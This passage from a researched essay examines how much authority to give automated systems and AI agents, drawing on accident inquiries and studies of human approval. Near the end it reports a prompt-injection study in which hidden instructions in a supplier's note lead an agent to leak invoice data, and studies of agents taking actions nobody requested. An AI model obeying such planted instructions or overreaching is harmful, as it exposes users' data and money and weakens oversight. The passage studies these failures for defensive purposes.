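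Harm can also build up from steps that are each permitted. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers avoided this by splitting large deposits into smaller ones, which Congress made a crime in 1986. An AI agent could split a payment without meaning to evade anything, because smaller payments go through. Armesto and Kolb note that a company may let the same person draft payments and approve payments, but forbid them to do both for one payment. To enforce this, the company has to recognize which steps belong together. A limit on the total avoids part of the problem because it counts every payment, related or not, but it cannot add up different kinds of harm, such as a small data leak and a small delivery delay.

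These difficulties show that setting limits requires forecasts, though often easier ones, such as how much a company usually pays in a month. But records of what is usual come from ordinary times, which is why the hospital's cap on mask orders failed in the outbreak.

### What the least demanding limits cost

Among the limits described here, aggregate caps, reversibility and expiry generally need the least foresight, because a principal can set them without listing the ways a system could fail.

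A principal can set an aggregate cap by how much it could survive losing, without predicting how the delegate will behave. A company that could survive losing $330,000 but not $1,000,000 can set its cap from that fact alone. But once the total is used up, the cap stops good actions along with bad ones. A fault early in the month could exhaust the allowance and leave the company unable to pay its staff.

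Allowing only reversible actions requires even less knowledge of possible mistakes, but people have to notice the mistakes in time. If a bank can recall a payment for only three days and a company checks its accounts once a week, the company will discover many errors too late. It can test this in advance by deliberately making a wrong payment and trying to get it back. The larger problem is that much valuable work is irreversible. An agent that can hold seats but not buy tickets can't get anyone onto a flight, and in an emergency there may be no reversible action that helps.

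An expiry date on a permission limits how long a mistaken judgment about a system can last, even if nobody discovers the mistake. It doesn't reduce the harm done before then, so it works best with a cap on the total. Someone also has to keep renewing the permission, and people forget, as when websites go offline because their owners didn't renew a certificate. For a system that people depend on, an expired permission can be replaced by a narrower one, as in Shajari's design. The hospital's agent would then go back to recommending orders if nobody renewed its authority to place them.

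## What do accidents show about too much authority and too little?

Every limit blocks some useful actions, so a principal would like to know whether too much authority or too little does more harm. Official inquiries into accidents provide the most detailed evidence. They reconstruct events, often minute by minute, and establish who could make which decisions and what warnings people had received.

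### When a system could do too much

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million after its software made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an update of the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. On that server, a setting meant for the new code switched on an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old program had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the program. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders long after the customers had their shares. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers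 that were working correctly, which made them do the same.

Knight did have limits. One kept the price of many orders within 9.5 percent of the market price, but it didn't restrict how many orders the software could send. Another set a $2 million ceiling on the account where the unexplained shares piled up, but nothing stopped the software when the account passed it. Staff had to notice the breach on a monitoring screen that showed the positions but not the limits.

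By the end, Knight had unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they built up evenly, the account passed its $2 million ceiling in under a second. An automatic stop at that ceiling might have been too strict, because the account also held positions from other sources. But a stop at $100 million would have taken effect after about 40 seconds. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its positions, which on $100 million would have been about $7 million.

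Nobody at Knight foresaw the sequence, but the firm had reason to expect runaway orders of some kind. The SEC's 2010 rule on automatic order checks addressed that danger, and Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule. Ten months before the disaster, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks quoted prices from test data. It repaired that system without asking whether others might also send bad orders. On the morning of the disaster, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

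MCAS, the software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, also had a cap on each action but none on the total. It pushed the aircraft's nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail when a sensor showed the nose too high. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that MCAS was originally designed to move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing's managers let it work at lower speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. It could act repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor at a time.

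In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta activated MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

People at Boeing had noticed both weaknesses. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether one faulty sensor could mislead the software. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS was undoing his adjustments to the tail. When asked about this, an engineer said that a pilot might fight the software and gradually lose the correct setting, but did not consider this a safety problem. Participants in a review meeting agreed that no redesign was necessary.

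Boeing's safety analysis also depended on a forecast that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, an assumption that followed official guidance. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian inquiry, found that Boeing's simulator tests of unwanted activation covered a movement of 0.6 degrees but not 2.5, and did not cover repeated activation. Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so it did not have to do the detailed analysis that could have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor. Yet Boeing had recorded in 2015 that a response slower than 10 seconds proved catastrophic in a test.

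Boeing had already built a more restricted version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. It used two sensors, had less power and moved the tail only once per activation, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick. Similar limits would probably have prevented both 737 MAX crashes. Boeing had raised the limit on tail movement from 0.6 degrees to correct poor handling near a stall, so restoring the old limit would have made handling worse. Allowing one large movement but no repeats would have kept most of the improvement. When US regulators let the 737 MAX fly again in 2020, MCAS compared two sensors and could act only once each time the nose rose too far.

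Waiting can also be deadly with the US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was coming in to land, killing both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning the crew. Patriot's software classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radar. Its criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could not see the wider picture of air traffic. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and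 trust the system.

Commanders then limited Patriot by putting its launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode, but nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this failed. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The officer did not know, or had forgotten, that a ready launcher would fire by itself. An interceptor launched at the false track and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

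After that, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask for permission. The ban effectively removed Patriot from the war, but no more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm it might have done.

Patriot had been very good at its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot stopped eight and probably the ninth. But friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same month, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft. That is about one for every 20,000 missions, but nearly a fifth of Patriot's 11 engagements. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a tiny error rate made a large share of the targets friendly.

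The identification equipment had performed badly in many exercises, and Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about using the automatic mode. The British inquiry wanted narrower criteria that matched the missiles Iraq was known to have. Those criteria would have required a correct forecast of what Iraq might fire. The inquiry also thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the battery crew had waited. A rule that batteries with poor communications must wait longer before firing in self-defense might therefore have saved the Tornado, at some risk to the soldiers.

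### When people or machines had to ask

On 6 July 1988, the crew of Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, restarted a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed a safety valve. Gas condensate leaked and exploded at about 10 pm. Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, pumped oil into the same pipeline to shore, and the pressure they maintained probably drove more oil back into the fire. Their managers could see the fire but kept producing, in Claymore's case for about an hour. Twenty minutes after the explosion, the heat burst a gas pipeline from Tartan, and more gas pipelines burst later. The disaster killed 167 people.

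The managers of the two platforms connected to Piper Alpha had the authority to stop production, though people often say they did not. A British law of 1971 made each manager responsible for safety on his own platform. But they were reluctant to use that authority without hearing from somebody else, and the explosion had cut communications that ran through Piper Alpha. Restarting would be expensive, and a manager who stopped production unnecessarily would have to explain it to the company. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that Claymore's manager was reluctant to take responsibility for the shutdown, and that neither manager was prepared for an emergency on a connected platform.

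Consultants had warned the owner, Occidental, that a long fire fed by the gas pipelines could destroy the platform. A simple standing order to stop producing if a connected platform was on fire or out of contact might have helped, but it might not have saved many lives. The first gas pipeline burst so early that only an almost immediate shutdown could have delayed the rupture, and the pipelines still held a great deal of gas after production stopped.

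On Piper Alpha, a limit on automation did harm. The fire pumps could start automatically, but the crew switched them to manual whenever divers were in the water, even far from the intakes, so that no diver would be sucked in. After the explosion, nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Switching to manual only when divers were near the intakes would have protected the divers and left the pumps on automatic the rest of the time.

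At Fukushima, a manager ignored an order to stop pumping seawater into a reactor that had lost its cooling. Masao Yoshida ran the plant for the power company TEPCO, and his workers began pumping seawater into reactor 1 on 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami. Seawater ruins a reactor permanently, but fresh water was running out. Officials at the prime minister's office in Tokyo were still discussing whether seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction when a TEPCO executive there telephoned Yoshida and told him to stop. Head office went along with this. Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of pumping to ignore what he was about to hear. He then announced over the video link to Tokyo that the pumping would stop, but the pumping continued. The prime minister approved the use of seawater about half an hour later.

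TEPCO's engineers calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 meters could reach the Fukushima Daiichi plant, but the company did not act on this. Its emergency plans also did not anticipate that decisions about pumping would pass through the prime minister's office. When the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, was ordered to stop pumping seawater into a reactor, he secretly continued. He was closer to the reactor and probably judged the danger better. But his disobedience may have changed little, because much of the fuel had already melted and much of the water, TEPCO later found, had escaped through side pipes before reaching it. The case is better evidence that superiors far from the reactor can give a bad order than that ignoring the order prevented a disaster.

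During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis had to ask for help more often than its staff could answer. The power cut darkened traffic lights across the city and affected 130,000 customers at its height, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

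Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first put its cars on the road. They worked in smaller outages, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, but Waymo had not prepared for many cars in a large fleet needing a check for the same reason at once. This resembles the earlier example, in which a scrambled list of account numbers misdirected all the company's payments, except that here the shared fault overwhelmed the people who were supposed to check. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, adds that some stalled cars blocked others. Staff might then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

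As the power cut continued, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo has since begun giving the cars more information about regional outages. Giving the cars more authority to cross the junction would have shortened the queue. A better safe default, such as parking at the curb after 30 seconds without an answer, would also have shortened it, without requiring Waymo to trust the cars' judgment at the junction any further.

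### The six cases together

| Case | Who or what held authority | What people had foreseen | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Trading software, with no automatic stop | Runaway orders in general, but not this fault | An aggregate limit that stopped new orders |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Flight software that could act repeatedly | A faulty sensor and repeated activation | Two sensors and one activation at a time |
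| Patriot, 2003 | A largely automatic system and its crews | Poor identification of friendly aircraft | A longer wait for batteries with poor communications |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | Each platform's manager, who hesitated to use it | A long fire fed by gas pipelines | A standing order to stop when a connected platform burns |
| Fukushima seawater, 2011 | The plant manager, until Tokyo intervened | A very high tsunami, but not the intervention | A rule that cooling continues during a dispute, though probably with little effect |
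| Waymo, 2025 | The cars, subject to confirmation by staff | Small power cuts, but not a citywide one | Wider authority to cross, or parking when no answer comes |

In most of these cases, somebody needed to know beforehand whether stopping was safe. Stopping would have protected Knight and would have been right on Claymore, but it would have cut off the cooling at Fukushima, and it blocked the streets in San Francisco. A principal can usually judge whether stopping is safe from how the system works, without predicting what will go wrong.

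The cases also suggest that better foresight might not have been enough. Boeing, the US Army and Occidental had each been warned about the danger that later killed people. A stricter limit might have worked even though nobody took the warnings seriously. But the managers who discounted the warnings would have had to agree to the limit, and Boeing's managers instead gave MCAS more power.

### Accidents that nobody can foresee

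In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. He described two features that make this likely, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to pause or substitute something else.

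Perrow's main example was the accident at Three Mile Island. A valve there stuck open but looked closed on the control panel, because its light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Each fault was small enough for the operators to deal with separately, but together the faults led them to misunderstand what was happening while the reactor was losing its cooling water.

Complexity or tight coupling alone is less dangerous. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department seldom spreads quickly to the others. A dam is tightly coupled, but people can understand fairly well how it might fail. Nuclear power plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected unforeseeable combinations of small faults to cause disasters there eventually. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they happen often.

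Perrow's theory may also explain why it is so hard to decide who should have authority. Operators of a complex system should be free to decide, because they can investigate a strange situation as it develops, but if the system is also tightly coupled, they have no time to investigate and should follow strict, prearranged orders. Perrow thought that no organization could fully provide both arrangements at once. The Patriot crews, for example, had to question a doubtful track and also fire within a minute.

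Some limits can make a system less tightly coupled. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, says that the damage an autonomous system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long people take to correct a failure. In the simplest case, where harm builds up steadily:

damage = harm per minute × minutes until someone corrects it

Knight lost about $10 million for every minute its software kept trading. A rate limit would have reduced the loss per minute, and an automatic stop would have reduced the number of minutes. Because neither depends on the cause of the failure, Perrow's theory is a strong argument for such limits. But safeguards are also parts of the system and can interact with the rest of it. The standby rule for Patriot's launchers relied on officers remembering what "ready" meant in automatic mode, and it contributed to the second shooting.

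Leveson and colleagues also object to Perrow's argument. They say he treats backup equipment as the engineer's main defense, when engineers can also simplify a design or loosen the connections between its parts. If they are right, accidents are inevitable only for some designs.

It is also hard to tell which accidents were unforeseeable. Perrow did not count several famous disasters, including the loss of the shuttle Challenger, as normal accidents because he attributed them to more ordinary failures. Hawley considers the Patriot shootings normal accidents, yet his 1992 paper had warned of the danger. Of the six cases here, Knight's comes closest to Perrow's description because it combined an old program, a reused setting, a missed server and a repair that spread the fault. Even so, a second technician checking the update would probably have prevented the accident.

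In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan put Perrow's theory to a harder test, using the history of American nuclear weapons. He compared it with the high-reliability researchers' view that good organization can make dangerous technology very safe. The record seemed to favor their view, because nobody had ever started a nuclear war by accident. Sagan therefore searched military archives for close calls.

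One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and raised the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases, but someone had wired the one at Volk Field in Wisconsin wrongly, and it gave the signal for war. Pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

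In another case, a safeguard created the danger. The United States kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked the base or the equipment had failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. Sagan pointed out that if the plane had hit the radar, or if a bomb had gone off, commanders would have lost the radar and the bomber together, as they expected to in a real attack.

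Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He added that the organizations often learned little from these incidents because people hid mistakes or blamed someone junior. Defenders of the high-reliability view can answer that all the incidents ended safely, and that in many of them somebody noticed the problem and stopped it, as the officer at Volk Field did. The archives cannot settle this, because Perrow's theory predicts an accident eventually but not by any date, and so is compatible with a safe record of any length. Whether a close call counts as a near disaster or a success also depends on what would have happened if one more thing had gone wrong.

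### Surprises that left no inquiry

Sagan's search shows how much the official record of accidents leaves out. Governments investigate disasters, but they seldom investigate cases where a limit blocked a bad action or an operator quietly handled something unusual. Knight, for example, had automatic stops on some strategies in one of its trading groups, but no one would have investigated any losses those stops prevented.

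The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the evening before it crashed. KNKT examined that earlier flight only because the next one crashed. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the captain worked out that he should cut the electric power to the tail adjustment. The crew flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the tail by hand. The captain reported disagreements between the instruments, but not the continuous stall warning or the tail moving by itself. Mechanics worked on the problems he had listed and returned the aircraft to service.

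This crew was free to use its judgment, and it handled a fault in software that the manuals did not explain. But the captain also used that freedom to continue to his destination. KNKT knew of 27 cases since 2001 in which a Boeing 737's stall warning had sounded during or soon after takeoff. The crew turned back in 18 of them and diverted to another airport in three. KNKT called the decision to continue "highly unusual". If the captain had turned back or reported everything, investigators might have found the fault in time. Because he coped with the fault, the company did not see how serious it was.

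A count of disasters can therefore point in the wrong direction. Suppose that inquiries describe nine disasters under wide authority and three under narrow authority. Wide authority looks three times as dangerous. But suppose the systems with wide authority met 9,000 surprises and the others met 1,000:

| | Surprises | Disasters | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide authority | 9,000 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 |
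| Narrow authority | 1,000 | 3 | 3 in 1,000 |

With these invented numbers, narrow authority is three times as dangerous per surprise, but real numbers might favor either side. The inquiries give the number of disasters, but nobody has counted the surprises.

Some harms are also more likely than others to prompt an inquiry. A system that does too much may produce a crash or a huge loss with an obvious cause, while the harm from one that does too little is often delay spread over many people. If 10,000 passengers each arrive 20 minutes late, they lose more than 3,000 hours in total, but a government is unlikely to open an inquiry.

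Stories about disobedience have the opposite bias, because people like to retell the ones that turned out well. Yoshida became famous for keeping the seawater flowing. Fewer people know that early the next morning, operators at the same plant shut down reactor 3's emergency cooling pump without properly informing their managers. They feared the pump would break and expected to use another one. The replacement did not work, and the reactor went without water for more than six hours. The government's inquiry criticized the operators.

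The warnings we hear about are also a selected sample. After a disaster, investigators search hundreds of thousands of documents for anyone who predicted it. Engineers on a large project raise many concerns, most of them about things that never happen. The Boeing engineer's question about a single sensor looks prophetic in hindsight, but judging whether such questions are useful forecasts would require examining all the other concerns as well. Hawley saw this kind of hindsight after the F/A-18 was lost, when an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not stopped the missile in flight.

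A fair comparison of too much authority and too little would start with the surprises and follow what happened after each one, whether or not anyone was hurt. Airlines come closest to having the records for this, because their aircraft record every flight and the United States has had a confidential system for reporting near misses since 1976. But those reports are voluntary, so they do not show how often such events happen. The comparison would also have to count the harm caused by delay and the useful actions that a limit blocked. The people judging whether a decision was reasonable should not know how it turned out.

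The systems being compared would also have to face similar surprises. Principals tend to put stricter limits on more dangerous work, so tightly limited systems may have more accidents even if the limits help. An automatic system's mistakes should also be compared with those people make in the same job. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed it was diving towards them, although the ship's own data showed it climbing. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* recalls that in December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook a US jet for a missile and shot it down. More human control over Patriot might prevent some errors of this kind, but not all of them.

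Assigning authority at random is the best way to make the groups comparable. In small power cuts, Waymo could let half its cars cross at traffic lights that have lost power without human approval and require approval for the other half, then compare delays and collisions. The same experiment would be unethical with nuclear weapons or airliners, though simulators could provide part of the answer. Even with taxis, delays would be much easier to measure than collisions. If 7,000 crossings produced no crashes, Waymo could be 95 percent confident only that the crash rate was below about 1 in 2,300. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million would take about 3 million crossings without a crash.

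## Can human approval cover what the limits leave out?

Limits always leave something out, and the usual remedy is to have the system ask a person when it reaches a limit. The travel agent described earlier may hold a cheap seat on its own but needs approval to buy a ticket. With this arrangement, whoever writes the limits doesn't seem to need to foresee every event, because a person will look at each unusual case as it comes up.

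But the person has only so much time. If it takes two minutes to check a request properly, one reviewer can handle 30 an hour. When more arrive,

minutes per request = 60 × reviewers ÷ requests per hour

At 300 requests an hour, a single reviewer has 12 seconds for each. A company could hire ten reviewers, or let one keep taking two minutes per request and accept a backlog. Either way, one surprise can set off many requests at once, as the San Francisco power cut did for Waymo's cars.

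Hiring more reviewers doesn't make harmful requests easier to notice. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each will see a harmful one about once every 33 hours of work.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators of automated industrial plants, explained why people are badly placed to do this kind of work. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who then takes over mainly when something has gone wrong. That takes more skill than ordinary running, but the operator now gets less practice. People who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly starts without that knowledge.

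Bainbridge also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An approval prompt at least tells the person when to look, but it also presents an action that the machine has already chosen. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when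 the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82 to 46 percent. The results show that expertise protects only partly against automation bias, though the figures can't be applied directly to clinics, because a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong so often.

Hospitals also have long experience with prompts that interrupt people, such as software that warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations when they prescribe. Doctors can override these warnings and let the prescription go ahead. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care. The clinicians accepted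 fewer than 1 percent of the drug alerts. With each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 percent. At that rate, four more reminders would cut that likelihood to about a quarter of its earlier level.

Clinicians with more patients were no more likely to ignore alerts, and responses to new reminders did not decline over the months. Clinicians seemed to ignore alerts because they received so many and because alerts about the same patient were repeated. A company may therefore gain more by cutting needless approval requests than by reducing its reviewers' other work.

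But a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts. Experts judged between 29 and 100 percent of those overrides appropriate, depending on the study. People may click past a warning because they are tired of warnings or because the warning is wrong, and the override rate counts both.

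### Do people improve a machine's decisions?

A fallible reviewer could still improve the combined decision. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

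The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Combining the two gave a gain of 0.46 over people alone where people were better, and a loss of 0.54 relative to the AI alone where the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent and the AI 73 percent, but together they scored 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

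Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering 420 papers on generative AI. People and AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed this comparison.

These averages are weaker evidence against approval than they appear. They weight all mistakes within an experiment about equally, whereas a principal uses approval mainly to stop a few very harmful ones. A reviewer who wrongly rejects ten good payments and stops one ruinous one lowers the system's accuracy but may save the company. People may also be better than the AI at unusual cases, even if they are worse on average. Using approval as a backstop depends on that assumption, which the experiments mostly didn't test.

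Governments have made the same assumption in law. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in areas such as bail and child welfare. He found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot oversee algorithms as these policies expect. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Second, promising oversight makes a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use, and then shifts the blame for its errors to frontline workers with little power.

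Green would make an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before starting. If an agency expects people to overrule an algorithm constantly, he thinks it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

### How people answer agents' requests

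Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's AI programming agent approve 97 percent of its requests to act. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully users read them. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding job and, partway through, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests. People often call this decline approval fatigue.

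Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automatic check, which blocked 937 of them. People caught only six that the check had missed, so using both would have blocked 943. Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with that check. The testers were not working on their own code and may have cared less than an owner would. The researchers also chose the dangerous commands beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show how well people or the check would deal with a danger nobody had listed.

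Some users stop reviewing altogether and run agents in "YOLO mode", in which the agent acts without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105. Approval was automatic in 80 of the reports, and in 31 the request displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. Approving a command to run a setup script, for example, permits whatever the script contains. Interviews and other evidence in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, so a long run of approvals is poor evidence that users trust an agent.

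In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that overreached.

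Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They could have settled these decisions in advance, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent asked. When it asked about one of the seven, they agreed two-thirds of the time. After statistical adjustment, this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve every action. Some participants may have liked the extra actions, since nearly everyone agreed to an unrequested call to the airport.

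### When approval works

Defenders of approval can reply that these are bad conditions for any reviewer, and that people review well when requests are few, time is ample and they have information that doesn't come from the agent. Anthropic's figures partly support this. Its users reject only 3 percent of requests for single actions but 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are clearly reading the plans.

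Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested the value of information directly in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

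Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests like this, half of them unsafe. They approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests with a conventional short prompt, and 24 percent with a prompt that displayed the user's original instruction, the exact action and the earlier steps that explained it. The second prompt raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and slightly reduced approval of legitimate requests, from 92 to 86 percent. A plain chronological list of the same facts did almost as well, so most of the benefit came from having the facts. They came from a separate record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's description of them.

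Still, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though half the requests they saw were unsafe. A reviewer at work might see hundreds of safe requests in a row.

The earlier payments example assumed that the reviewer would never approve a mistaken payment above the $1,000 cap. At the higher error rate, the agent would ask to make one mistaken payment of $1,000,000 a month. If the reviewer instead approved a quarter of these, the company would lose an average of $250,000 a month. A reviewer would probably notice a request that large at a company whose payments average $300, but this is less reliable than a cap. The company could add a second, higher cap that nobody can lift by clicking "approve". Anthropic's automatic check similarly blocks sending secrets outside the company unless the user leaves the mode that uses the check or runs the command personally.

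The example also suits human review, because checking 20 large payments a month at two minutes each takes only 40 minutes, and the reviewer can telephone the supplier. Lowering the cap would protect the company from more small errors but would also send the reviewer more requests. If every payment needed review, the same person would spend 33 hours a month on them. Past some point, a tighter limit therefore weakens the review that supports it.

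### Approving the system instead of each action

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that people should certify autonomous weapons beforehand instead of trying to control each attack as it happens. Commanders would decide which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. Separately, the makers and the military would have to prove in testing that the weapon identifies such targets better than people do in similar circumstances.

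Her main reason is that people decide badly under pressure. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had full control but little time. Planners who choose a fixed target may have days or weeks and can consult analysts and lawyers.

Time alone is not enough, as another of Cummings's cases shows. In 1999, NATO planned an attack on a supply warehouse in Belgrade, but the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy about 500 yards away and killed three journalists. The planners had used faulty maps, and the review did not catch the mistake. Certification also requires the forecasting that approval was supposed to avoid, because testers have to think of the conditions to test. Cummings acknowledges that engineers cannot yet predict very confidently how such systems will behave in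 conditions no one foresaw. Her proposal is strongest where the situation changes little between the decision and the action, as with a missile aimed at a bridge.

European law requires human oversight but does not generally require human approval of each act. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

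None of these rules apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association. Once the rules apply, awareness of automation bias may not help much, because Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine's work.

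### Recognizing what nobody expected

Recognizing a problem is often easier than predicting it. Pash could hardly have foreseen that a long tool name would lead Lobstar Wilde to give away its tokens. If the agent had needed his approval, he could have seen, without knowing the cause, that something was wrong with sending 52 million tokens to a stranger. But this would have depended on the source of the information in the approval prompt. The agent had mistaken the tokens for about $300 worth, so a description in its own words would probably have looked like one of its usual small gifts. A figure taken from the wallet would have revealed the error.

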